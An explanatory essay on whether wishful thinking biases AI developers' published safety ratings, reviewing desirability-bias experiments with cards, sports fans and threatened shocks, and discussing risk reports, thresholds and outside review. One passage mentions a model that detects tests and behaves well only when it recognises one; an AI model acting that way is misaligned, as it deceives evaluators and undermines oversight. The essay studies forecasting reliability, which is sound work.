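# Desirability bias in AI developers' forecasts about the safety of their own systems

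## What desirability bias is, and how AI developers state the risk of their own systems

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is the effect that wanting an outcome has on how likely a person judges it to be. A football fan may be showing it if they give their team a 70% chance of winning when a neutral observer with the same knowledge would say 55%. A manager may also be showing it if they expect a product to sell because their bonus depends on the sales. Psychologists have run experiments on the effect since the early 1950s, mostly with card games and small sums of money.

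Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI developers test their own models and publish judgments of how dangerous those models are. One of the dangers is misalignment, which means that an AI system acts on aims or habits its developer did not intend. The people who make these judgments work for the developer and would presumably prefer to find that the model is safe. It is hard to establish whether that preference biases their judgments, partly because several other things can produce the same optimistic forecast.

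### What counts as desirability bias

In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the experiments on desirability bias and defined it as a causal effect of desire on expectation. Wanting an outcome must raise a person's estimate of its likelihood, or wanting to avoid it must lower that estimate. Without the desire, the same person with the same knowledge would give a different estimate.

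Overoptimism is broader than desirability bias and means judging good outcomes more likely than the facts warrant, for any reason. People can do this without being swayed by what they want. They may underestimate their risk of a disease because they don't know what makes a person vulnerable to it, or bet on a roulette number because it seems "due". AI evaluators can also be overoptimistic for reasons unrelated to their wishes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would fool evaluators equally well whether or not they had a financial stake in the company.

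A correlation between what people want and what they expect doesn't prove that the desire caused the expectation either. In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted a Roosevelt win and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted a Hoover win. Krizan and Windschitl point to explanations other than wishful thinking. What voters knew about a candidate could have shaped both their preference and their forecast, or voters could have come to prefer the candidate they expected to win. Similarly, engineers who think the risks of AI are manageable are probably more willing to join an AI company than engineers who think them grave, so the staff could be more optimistic than outsiders even if the job changed nobody's mind.

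Desirability bias is a form of motivated reasoning, which is any search for evidence, or weighing of it, that leans towards a preferred conclusion. In an experiment by Ditto and Lopez, people took a test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Those who believed the deficiency was bad for them took longer to accept the result, were more likely to repeat the test and trusted it less. An AI team would be doing something similar if it reran a safety test with alarming results until they were no longer alarming, but accepted reassuring results the first time. Krizan and Windschitl find the evidence for motivated reasoning in general compelling but the evidence on forecasts surprisingly thin, so the general evidence is not enough to prove wishful forecasting.

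The effect of desire also depends on the form of the forecast. In an outcome prediction, a person picks what will happen, such as "win" or "lose". In a likelihood judgment, they state how probable an outcome is, in a number or in words. In the 2007 review, wanting an outcome changed people's predictions of chance events but not their likelihood judgments about them. Developers mostly publish likelihood judgments in words, which are less precise than numbers. The psychologist Ziva Kunda noted that a person who believes in a 60% chance might call it "slightly likely" or "somewhat likely", depending on which they would like to be true.

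### What developers publish, and what hangs on it

The most common document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safety findings. A risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic's February 2026 report covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use and the safeguards around them, and rates each kind of catastrophic risk in words such as "very low". Anthropic plans a new one every three to six months. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) deliberately avoided that label in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because they were describing the risk as they saw it, and "safety case" might have implied that they had met a risk threshold set in advance.

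Employees write these documents and their superiors approve them. Under Anthropic's current policy, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and decide on the development and release plans that follow from it. The board normally learns of these decisions afterwards. Its approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that the company adds little to the risk other developers already pose. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but added that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

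A developer that finds its own model too risky under its safety policy may have to delay the product and the revenue from it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development. OpenAI, for example, committed not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic has since loosened the link between a finding of high risk and a delay. Its earlier policy required it to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The version in force since February 2026 separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

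The thresholds leave room for judgment. In a February 2026 entry in its policy log, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A preference for one answer could influence such assessments without anyone noticing.

Regulators also read the results. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, by default every three months. A system card can satisfy part of the state's disclosure requirements, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. The results can therefore affect a developer's releases, revenue and legal obligations. Which results a developer would prefer is less obvious than it seems,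 because an AI company may profit from a reputation for candour or for building formidable models.

### Control and checking

Krizan and Windschitl attach two qualifications to the idea of desirability bias, and both bear on AI developers.

Wanting an outcome can be a legitimate reason to think it more likely if the forecaster can influence it. A runner who badly wants to win a race will train harder, and is right to expect a better result because of it. The classic experiments on desirability bias therefore use events that the forecaster cannot influence. An AI developer has partial control over whether its model causes harm, because it chooses how to train the model, who can use it and how closely to monitor it. When its staff forecast that the model will do no great harm, they are partly forecasting how diligent they will be in making those choices.

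That defence covers only part of a risk rating. It covers whether the company would catch a misbehaving model, since that depends on future effort. But wanting a finished model to be safe doesn't change whether it already has dangerous aims. The company can retrain the model, but then the question is about a different one. Developers have only partial control over misuse by outsiders.

Krizan and Windschitl allow that desire may also lead people to believe they have more control than they do. They would count the resulting optimism as desirability bias only if desire caused the inflated sense of control. They cite a study by McKenna in which people thought themselves less likely than others to have a car accident as a driver but not as a passenger. A developer that overrated its own monitoring would resemble McKenna's drivers, and an outsider would still have to find out whether the cause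 was desire or inexperience.

The other qualification is that people restrain their optimism when they expect someone to compare their judgment with the truth. Forecasts often face this test when the event happens or fails to, which Krizan and Windschitl (2009) call a "moment of truth" in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*. An opinion about one's own character may never be tested this way. People who fear disappointment can even rate a good outcome as less likely than the evidence supports.

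Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to check against outcomes. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% when the true figure is 2%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would still be about 82% (0.98^10), compared with 99% if the company were right. A decade without a disaster is therefore only weak evidence that the company's estimate was accurate rather than twenty times too low. A verbal risk rating with no end date is even harder to check.

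Developers still face some checks on this bias. Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only to the extent that they can build a reasonable justification for it, which is harder in a published argument with critical readers. Smaller forecasts, such as whether users will get round a safeguard within months of a release, can also be checked against what happens. But the restraint that Krizan and Windschitl expect of someone predicting tomorrow's share prices is probably much weaker in someone judging the chance of a catastrophe.

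### Sincere error and strategic reporting

In the cases so far, forecasters believed their own forecasts. Forecasters can also publish a number that differs from what they believe because it brings them some advantage. This is called strategic reporting, and the best-studied examples come from construction.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sorts the causes of failed forecasts into delusion, deception and bad luck. Deluded planners honestly expect success because they focus on the current project and forget how similar ones went. Deceptive planners understate costs so that their own project wins the funding. The Sydney Opera House had an initial budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, an overrun of 1,400%. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, maintains that politicians publicised a budget one eighth of the real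 one to get the building approved, which would mean an overrun of about 100% against the real budget. He has a stake in this account because his father took the blame for the costs, but it illustrates how one forecast can combine delusion and deception in very unequal amounts.

Honest delusion and deliberate deception need different remedies. In *Delusions of Success* (2013), a comment on an article by Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Flyvbjerg argues that honestly deluded executives will welcome a better forecasting method. He argues that it will not help executives who deliberately distort their estimates under organisational pressure, because they already know the estimates are wrong. For deception, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend transparency, accountability and changed incentives. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), deception is the better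 explanation where political and organisational pressure is high, and the weaker one where it is absent.

A reader of an AI risk report sees only the published rating, and can't tell whether a developer that wrote "very low" was sincerely optimistic or deliberately understating the risk. Both can also influence the same report. Experts might draft it in good faith and executives might then soften it, or experts might write what they guess the executives want to read. California's statute bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, an exemption that covers wishful thinking if it is sincere and defensible.

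### Three ways to test for the bias

In the cleanest test of desirability bias, researchers give everyone the same information, randomly assign who gains from which outcome, and compare the forecasts. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the stake. An AI company could run such a test quite cheaply by giving two randomly assigned groups of evaluators the same results and promising one group a bonus if the model ships. Existing AI data don't allow this comparison because staff chose their employer and didn't receive their shares at random.

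Without random assignment, researchers can compare people who have a stake in the outcome with people who don't, as long as both groups see the same evidence. This is hard to arrange because, as Krizan and Windschitl point out, researchers have to match what the two groups know as well as how much they know. A rough version of this comparison is possible with AI data. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), METR and an internal review team could both read the passages withheld from the public, and Bowman and colleagues add that both had further evidence. Both endorsed the company's rating of the risk but had doubts about parts of the argument.

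That agreement is some evidence, but it is weaker than agreement between ratings reached independently. The outside reviewers started from a draft that already contained the company's rating, and the authors then revised the draft with them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers secretly raised or lowered a house's listing price by up to 11% before experienced estate agents visited and valued it. The agents' valuations followed the listing price, though the agents insisted that it had made no difference. The comparison would be fairer if the reviewers wrote down their own rating before seeing the developer's.

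The remaining test is to collect many forecasts whose outcomes are known and check whether the errors lean in one direction. Random errors should fall on both sides of the truth. In a study of 44 urban rail projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, construction ran 45% over budget on average and passenger numbers were about half the forecast, errors far too one-sided to be random. Such a record demonstrates overoptimism, but it doesn't show whether desire, deception or a poor method caused it.

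Forecasts of AI catastrophes have no track record to score. Anthropic's reports will yield only two to four sets of ratings a year, and a "very low" risk that never materialises doesn't prove the rating right. A revised rating doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong, either. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. The earlier rating may have been too optimistic, or the risk may have grown. Scoring could work for more modest forecasts with a deadline, if developers published enough of them.

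### Two measures of size

Experiments on desirability bias report their results on one of two scales, depending on what the participants had to say.

The usual measure for outcome predictions is the odds ratio. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In a 1953 experiment by Irwin, when a marked card won points, 61% of predictions were that it would come up, compared with 48% when it lost points. The odds were 61/39, or 1.56, in the winning condition and 48/52, or 0.92, in the losing one, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that winning or losing points made no difference to the predictions. The odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the two percentages, which is only 1.27.

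For stated probabilities, the measure is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). Suppose people who would profit from an event give it 54% on average, people who would not profit give it 50%, and answers in both groups have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standardised mean difference is then 4 / 20 = 0.2. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would be 0.8.

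By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Krizan and Windschitl translate these into odds ratios of roughly 1.4, 2.5 and 4.3, so Irwin's result falls between small and medium.

The choice of scale matters a good deal for rare events. Suppose a developer put a risk at 0.1% when the evidence supported 1%. The error would be less than one percentage point, which is hardly noticeable next to a spread of 20 points, but the developer's odds would be too low by a factor of about ten.

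## Card draws and staged contests: does wanting an outcome raise its stated probability?

Psychologists have often tested for desirability bias in the cleanest way, by randomly assigning who gains from which outcome. Most of these tests used packs of cards, because participants can know the true odds and have no prior preference among the cards. People predict a card more often when they stand to gain from it, but they give it almost the same probability. Later experiments replaced the cards with races, ball games and electric shocks, and their results are less consistent.

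### The marked-card experiment

Marks ran the original version with children in 1951. As Krizan and Windschitl describe it, each child saw five pairs of packs. Both packs in a pair held the same share of picture cards (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%), and Marks told the child the share. Drawing a picture card from one pack won the child a point, and drawing one from the other lost a point. Before each draw, Marks asked whether the child expected a picture, stressing that the question was about "what you really believe will happen".

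In the packs with 10% picture cards, almost half the children expected a picture when it would win them a point, and none did when it would lose them one. Irwin's 1953 experiment repeated this procedure with undergraduates, and the gap was much smaller, at 61% against 48%.

Rotter objected in 1954 that the participants had no need to separate their expectations from their wishes. A child who answers "picture" may be naming the card they would like. Later experimenters therefore urged people to be accurate or paid them for correct predictions. In 1955 Crandall and colleagues urged accuracy and still found the effect, but only for packs in which half the cards were marked. Across all the studies, the odds ratio was 2.09 with instructions or payment and 2.31 without. That difference isn't reliable, but there are too few studies to rule out a real one.

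Another worry was that participants usually picked the card themselves and might have trusted their own luck. Budescu and Bruderman had the experimenter pick the card for some participants, and in two of three experiments, who picked the card made no difference to the predictions.

### The 2007 meta-analysis

In their 2007 review, Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages results across studies and gives larger studies more weight. They left out Marks's study, which had an odds ratio of 15.9, far from all the others, and was the only one to test children. The table gives their averages, where g is the standardised mean difference.

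| Event | Answer people gave | Samples | People | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Outcome prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Games of chance | Likelihood judgment | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Naturalistic events, such as contests | Likelihood judgment | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

To turn the odds ratio of 2.26 into percentages, suppose people predict a marked card on 40% of draws when drawing it would cost them money. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 2.26 gives odds of 1.51, which is a probability of 1.51 / 2.51, or 60%. People would therefore predict the card on 60% of draws if they wanted it. Starting from 10%, the same ratio would give 20%.

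Wanting an outcome hardly changed the probabilities people stated for games of chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the confidence interval allows an average shift of about two points in either direction. The individual effects differed a good deal, and half ran towards pessimism. In one of the optimistic exceptions, Biner and colleagues let people draw from ten cards to win a hamburger. Hungry participants were more confident of drawing the winning card than those who had eaten (g = 0.40).

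The estimate of 0.20 for naturalistic events is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests. The averaging method assumes that all the studies measure one true effect, but the five effects range from −0.21 to 1.30. Without weighting by sample size, the average would be 0.52. The estimate also leaves out two experiments that found no significant effect, because their reports didn't give enough detail to calculate an effect size.

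The individual experiments are more informative than the average. Price divided people arbitrarily into two darts teams, and members of each team rated its chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. Klein promised participants $15 if a particular contestant won a ten-round game of estimating dots. The prize raised their stated probability that this contestant would win, but only if they had first learned who won the opening round. They seem to have needed a little evidence to justify their optimism, as Kunda would expect.

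In Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment, participants earned more if their teammate won a trivia contest. They were too optimistic about the teammate on easy topics, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard topics, such as baroque music, even though the opponent faced the same questions.

### Desire or attention?

Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu looked for desirability bias in stated probabilities and mostly failed to find it. In four experiments from 1995, participants judged the chance that a random draw from a coloured display or a jar of beads would produce a particular colour. The draw could win them money, and the most accurate participant earned a separate prize. In two experiments, the money had no reliable effect on the stated probabilities. In the other two, participants gave a somewhat lower probability to the colour that paid.

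Bar-Hillel and Budescu also tried more lifelike events. They asked people to imagine owning shares in one of two firms competing for a contract, and the imaginary shares did not change the probability people gave that firm of winning. An AI company's employee seems to be in a similar position, but Krizan and Windschitl doubt that participants had any reason to care which firm won. When a real ticket for a $75 lottery depended on the outcome, the probabilities rose slightly (g = 0.15). A similar ticket had no effect on forecasts of the Dow Jones stock index, perhaps because a $20 prize for accuracy reduced the bias, as some participants' comments suggested.

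Football is a harder test for sceptics of desirability bias, because its fans are notorious for wishful thinking. In *Predicting World Cup results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2007) used the 2002 and 2006 tournaments and promised each participant money if one randomly chosen team won its next match. Participants gave their team a higher probability of winning than did people who would be paid if its opponent won, which looked like desirability bias. In a follow-up, the researchers drew attention to one team without offering money, and participants again rated that team more likely to win, by a very similar margin. The researchers concluded that the apparent bias might come from salience, meaning that an outcome seems more likely when something makes it stand out.

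That conclusion rests on parsimony, because if attention alone can produce the effect, there is no need to add desire. But two different causes can have effects of equal size. Salience is also a poor explanation of the card experiments, because a card that would cost a dollar stands out as much as a card that would win one. If attention were the cause, people should predict both more often than a card with nothing riding on it, but they predict the costly card less often.

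### Biased guessing

*The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) considered four explanations for why cards produce such a strong effect when so little else does. The experimenter, who knew which cards paid, might have hinted at the answer. The stated share of marked cards might look larger to someone who wants to draw one. People might need less evidence to predict a good outcome, so they would predict a card with a 40% chance of being drawn if it pays but not if it costs them. Or they might judge the odds correctly and then guess the outcome they want.

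To exclude hints, the researchers kept each card's value on a computer and revealed it only to the participant. Fifteen students each faced 30 decks of ten cards. In each deck, drawing a card with a particular mark won the student a dollar, had no effect or lost the student a dollar, and every correct prediction earned 25 cents. The students predicted that mark 68.7% of the time when it won them money, 50.0% when it had no effect and 38.0% when it lost them money. The gap was widest when five of the ten cards carried the mark.

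This pattern fits the explanation the researchers favoured, biased guessing. A guess, in their sense, is a prediction that the person regards as partly arbitrary. When five of ten cards are marked, an optimistic guess is as likely to be right as a pessimistic one. When four are marked, a person can still guess "marked" without feeling inconsistent, because a marked card comes up 40% of the time.

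Trivia questions leave less room for desirability bias when people know something about the subject. Most people have some relevant knowledge about whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and they would have to contradict it to give the answer that pays. Thirty-nine students chose an answer 57.9% of the time when they would earn a dollar if it was true and 52.3% of the time when they would lose one, which was not a reliable difference. The researchers then added questions so obscure that neither answer seemed better, such as whether Paris got its first police force in 1676 or 1667. On those, the students chose an answer 48.3% of the time when they wanted it to be true and 30.8% when they did not.

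In another experiment, some students clicked a button to name the card, and others moved a slider between "definitely" one mark and "definitely" the other. With buttons, students named a card 72.3% of the time if it paid them and 37.7% if it cost them. With the slider, the average likelihood was 52.8% for a card that paid and 47.8% for a card that cost them. The five-point difference fell just short of statistical significance, and with about two dozen students in the slider group, the experiment could easily have missed a small but real effect.

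A shift in probability from 49% to 51% is enough to flip a choice made with buttons, so Windschitl and colleagues scored each slider answer only by which side of 50% it fell on. The gap between cards that paid and cards that cost money was still only 8 points, against 35 with the buttons. A separate group of 44 students gave both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" for every deck, and only the hunches leaned towards the cards that paid.

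Bar-Hillel and Budescu had pointed out a more mundane reason why the stated probabilities did not change. Someone who has just heard that half the cards are marked can answer "50%" without forming any expectation. Desire therefore has little chance to influence the stated probability in a card draw, and a fairer test needs an event whose odds people aren't told.

### Contests in which nobody supplies the odds

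In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues showed 269 students about six minutes of a college basketball game. A coin toss assigned each student a team, and the student would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball and trailed by one point. Half the students had to say which team would win, and 75.4% picked their assigned team. The others had to say which team was more likely to win, and 48.9% picked their assigned team, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the candy bar had no visible effect on their answers.

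The two questions are logically the same, and both offered only two answers. So, contrary to the 2010 explanation, the slider can't be the reason desire has little effect on likelihood judgments. Park and colleagues think people hear "who will win?" as an invitation to give a hunch and "who is more likely to win?" as a request to assess the evidence. When they asked 101 people how a coworker's question about a football match came across, the answers differed modestly in that direction.

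In an obstacle race study, the researchers randomly assigned 314 students to one of two runners, Hobie or Cody, and showed them still photographs in which Hobie led throughout, with Cody close behind. If their runner won, the students would look at funny pictures, and if he lost, they would have to write about a defeat of their own. Of those assigned to Cody, 82% predicted that he would win, but only 44% called him the more likely winner.

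Even so, the stake influenced the likelihood judgments. Of the students assigned to Hobie, 85% judged him the more likely winner, compared with 56% of those assigned to Cody. A version with a six-point scale gave much the same result. Both groups had been randomly assigned and had seen the same photographs. Park and colleagues noticed one difference that might explain why the race biased these judgments and the basketball game did not. They had told the race participants beforehand that they would be making a prediction, so the participants may have weighed the photographs in their runner's favour while viewing them. Nobody has tested that explanation by varying the advance notice alone.

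A forecaster may also want their answers to agree with each other. Russo and Corbin (2016), in *Not by desire alone*, asked 708 baseball fans about a game involving their favourite team. They gave some fans a puzzle designed to make them care about consistency. Among these fans, the bias grew if they stated their preference before their forecast, and shrank if they forecast first. Stating a preference may therefore add to the effect of having one.

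Another series of experiments separated uncertainty due to chance, as in a card draw, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, as in a trivia question. Most real forecasts involve some of both. If the biased-guessing account is right, chance should encourage optimism because it makes any prediction feel more like a guess.

In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues tested whether wanting an outcome makes people more likely to predict it. They randomly assigned 53 students to a blue or yellow team. The students inspected pairs of toy cars and predicted the winner of each race, hoping to earn a snack. When the cars looked equally fast, the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75% of the time and the blue team 43%. When the yellow car looked clearly faster, the figures were 85% and 83%, so the students' wishes affected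 their predictions mainly when the evidence was unclear.

Adding chance to the contests did not reliably change the bias. The cars ran on smooth tracks or down a board with posts and rough patches that threw them off course, and the bias was about the same on both. In a later computer game, 256 people saw two grids of coloured squares for four seconds and predicted which grid held more of a given colour. The preferred side gained about 13 points when the computer counted the whole grid, and about 20 points when it counted one section chosen at random.

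Across all the studies, the stake had a large average effect on predictions (a standardised difference of 1.11), and the extra effect of chance was small and not significant. The full-count version of the grid game still produced a bias, although it involved only missing knowledge and no chance, which counts against a central role for chance. These figures come from predictions, so they can't be read as shifts in stated probability.

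### Threatened harm

Nearly all of these experiments offered people something pleasant. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, suspected that fear is the stronger motive. In five experiments, 1,714 participants had to identify which of two patterns had appeared on a screen. If one particular pattern had appeared, the participant had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, or in later experiments a loss of money, within the next eight seconds. The participant's answer did not affect the shock. Correct answers earned a bonus, so participants did best by answering as accurately as they could.

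In all the experiments with a threat, people were worse at recognising the threatening pattern than the harmless one. The researchers varied which pattern was threatening across trials, so the patterns themselves can't explain the difference. Salience can't explain it either, because it should have made the threatening pattern easier to report. The bias grew when the image was more ambiguous, and some people showed it consistently more than others.

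The bonus for accuracy varied by a factor of up to 200. In the first three experiments, a larger bonus made people slower and, by their own account, more attentive, but no less biased. In the fourth, people could look at the pattern for as long as they liked, and a larger bonus reduced the bias among those who used the time to improve their accuracy. Paying for accuracy seems to reduce the bias only when more effort can make the evidence clearer.

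The fifth experiment, with 600 people, reproduced the wishful thinking about losses but found none about gains, where people leaned towards pessimism. Huseynov and colleagues had also found pessimism in 2022, when they tried to replicate an unpublished 2011 experiment by Mayraz that had reported wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues think the difference between losses and gains could explain the mixed results of earlier laboratory work, which dealt almost entirely with gains. They mainly measured which pattern people named, so the task was more like predicting an outcome than judging its likelihood. People were also identifying something they had just seen rather than forecasting a future event.

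### Which of these conditions a safety forecast resembles

A rating such as "very low" is a likelihood judgment, the kind of judgment that desire influences least. But an AI developer also has to decide, yes or no, whether its model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and the evidence for that decision can be partly subjective, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. Ambiguous evidence and a forced choice were also the conditions in which a snack was enough to sway people in the toy-car races.

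The finding that wanting an outcome doesn't change its stated probability comes mainly from card draws and similar games, in which participants could often work out the answer from the information they were given. Nobody gives a safety team the odds. The obstacle race is a closer match, because the students had to weigh the evidence themselves and knew from the start that they would have to make a forecast. AI evaluators also know this before they run their first test. Having a stake in the outcome clearly affected likelihood judgments in the race but had no effect in the basketball game, so it would be rash to assume that verbal risk ratings are free of the bias or to estimate its size.

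Like safety forecasts, the experiments on threatened harm ask people to judge how likely something bad is. If fear drives the bias, some of the bias would also affect outsiders, who would suffer from an AI catastrophe as much as the developer's staff. Comparing a company's rating with an outsider's would then miss the bias they share. Salience might have the opposite effect, since people who spend their days imagining catastrophes could come to think them more likely. Unlike participants waiting for a shock, who could not prevent it, a developer that finds a danger can try to fix it.

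The laboratory stakes were candy bars, a few dollars and mild shocks, whereas an employee's shares may be worth a fortune. Larger stakes don't necessarily make the employee's bias proportionally larger. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible losses, participants reported more anxiety but showed no measurable increase in wishful thinking.

The rarest outcome in the marked-card studies had a probability of 10%, and forecasts of catastrophe usually concern much smaller probabilities. If wanting to avoid a disaster divided its stated odds by 2.26, a developer would state a 1% risk as about 0.4%. The 2.26 figure comes from predictions about cards, and none of these experiments tested whether it applies to stated probabilities of rare disasters.

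## Football fans who forecast their own team

Football fans want their team to win far more than a student wants a candy bar. They have no control over the result, and they learn it within days. Researchers can therefore check fans' forecasts against public results, although they can't randomly assign anyone a favourite team.

### Early surveys of fans and voters

In a 1987 study by Babad, 93% of more than 1,000 soccer fans predicted before the game that their team would win. Krizan and Windschitl report that voters show the same pattern. Granberg and Brent studied three decades of US presidential races and found correlations of 0.42 to 0.68 between how people intended to vote and whom they expected to win, where 1 is a perfect match.

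If Babad's fans were evenly divided between opposing teams, at least half of the wins they predicted did not happen. That would show that the fans were too optimistic, but not why. Some fans may have picked a strong team to support, and most probably knew more about their own team's strengths than about the opponent's.

Fans might also have predicted a win out of loyalty without believing it. Babad and Katz (1991), in *Wishful Thinking*, surveyed fans in Israeli soccer stadiums and betting stations and found that explicitly telling them to be objective did not change their predictions. Fans also bet on their own team against their financial interest, so either they believed their predictions or they were willing to risk money out of loyalty.

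### A season of weekly forecasts

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, followed National Football League (NFL) fans through the 2008 season. Of the 902 fans they invited, 728 completed at least one weekly survey. The analysis covers the 386 who completed at least 14 of the 17 surveys, a cut-off the researchers had set in advance. Fans who dropped out picked their own team to win about as often as those who stayed.

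Each week, participants predicted the winner and the points margin of every game in the next round. They could earn up to $3.50, losing 25 cents for each point of average error in their margins. The week's best forecaster won a $50 gift card.

Fans picked their favourite team to win 69% of the time and other teams about half the time. On average, the favourite teams won exactly half their games. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a given team if it was their favourite. After adjustment for the bookmakers' expected margin, the actual result, the team's record, and how much the fan knew about the team and watched its games, the gap was still 16 points, so neither team quality nor familiarity explains much of it.

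Fans were as optimistic about their own team after four months of weekly results as after four weeks, although the bias dipped early in the season before growing again. Their predictions did come to match their team's pattern of wins and losses more closely. Massey and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who can tell warm days from cold ones but whose forecasts are ten degrees too high on average. The evidence for learning is weaker than the evidence for lasting bias, since the improvement disappeared when the researchers analysed predicted margins instead of predicted winners.

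They also looked for signs that desire was the cause. Before the season, participants rated how much they liked each team. The more they liked a team, the more often they picked it, even among teams other than their favourite. Each week, a randomly chosen half of the participants rated how badly they wanted their team to win its next game. Fans who wanted the win more were more likely to predict it. But they gave this rating after making their prediction, so predicting a win may have made some of them want it more.

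The bias was largest when the game was hardest to predict. When people with no attachment to a team picked it 30% of the time, its own fans picked it about half the time. When a team's true chance of winning was 50%, its fans predicted a win about 70% of the time. Massey and colleagues describe this as an even chance looking like a 70% chance to a fan, but the figure is the share of predictions that named the team. People can change their picks without changing their likelihood judgments, as they did in the basketball experiment by Park and colleagues.

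Researchers didn't assign the fans their teams, so these tests can't rule out every other cause. One possibility is salience, which Bar-Hillel and colleagues proposed to explain their World Cup results. Fans pay attention to their own team's big games as well as hoping for a win. Still, the season-long study covers strong preferences that people have held for years, which laboratory experiments could not.

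### Fifty dollars for the right answer

Massey and colleagues could not rule out that fans picked their team out of loyalty rather than because they expected it to win, since the payments for accuracy were small. Participants earned about $10 on average over the season. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, therefore offered larger payments for accurate predictions.

In the second week of the 2010 season, 770 NFL fans each predicted one game. Of these fans, 407 predicted their favourite team's game, and the other 363 predicted a game that involved neither their favourite nor their least favourite team. The researchers spread both groups over the same 14 games in nearly the same proportions. They promised each fan a gift certificate for a correct prediction, worth $5 for some and $50 for others.

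Suppose a fan's team has a 35% chance of winning. Picking it instead of its opponent lowers the fan's chance of winning the prize by 30 percentage points, which costs $1.50 on average with the small prize and $15 with the large one. Many fans who pick their team only out of loyalty should therefore switch to the opponent when the prize is large.

Fans picked their own team 81.0% of the time when $5 was at stake and 75.7% of the time when $50 was, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of these picks were sensible, since slightly more than half of the fans supported the team that bookmakers favoured. The odds of picking the stronger team were 4.5 times higher among its supporters than among neutral fans, and 4.9 times lower among the weaker team's supporters. For example, if 70% of neutral fans picked the stronger team, 91% of its supporters and 32% of its opponent's supporters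 would pick it.

A $50 prize may not be enough to make a devoted fan answer honestly, so Simmons and Massey also analysed 313 participants whom they called "true believers". They gave their predicted winner a better than even chance, said they would be surprised if it lost, rated themselves extremely motivated to be accurate, and said they genuinely believed their prediction. The bias was weaker among them but still large, with an overall odds ratio of 3.3 compared with 4.8 for the full sample. Simmons and Massey concluded that most of the optimism was sincere and that a small share of fans had probably picked their team without fully believing it would win.

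The test of belief relies on fans' own reports, and someone who picks a team out of loyalty may also claim to believe in it. The payment test has a different weakness, because a fan who picks the opponent for $50 is in effect betting against their own team, which many people dislike doing regardless of who they think will win.

### Refusing to bet against one's own side

*Betting Your Favorite to Win* (Morewedge, Tang and Larrick, 2018) tested whether people make "emotional hedges", which are bets against their own side whose winnings would soften the disappointment of a defeat. The six studies covered supporters of US presidential candidates and fans of professional and college sports teams. A majority preferred to bet on their own side, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*.

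In two of the studies, the researchers offered college sports fans a free bet that would pay a real $5 if their team lost, and more than 45% of the fans refused it. Optimism can't explain the refusals, because even a fan who gives the team a 90% chance of winning should see the bet as worth 50 cents on average.

Morewedge and colleagues attribute the refusals to identity, because accepting would signal to fans that they were less committed than they had thought. They found no evidence that superstition or fear of reprisals was the reason. People accepted more of these bets when the reward was larger, so they seem to weigh disloyalty against money. In *Disloyalty aversion*, Tang, Morewedge and colleagues (2017) found a similar reluctance to bet on the failure of someone close, which persisted when people bet in private and when betting on failure paid more.

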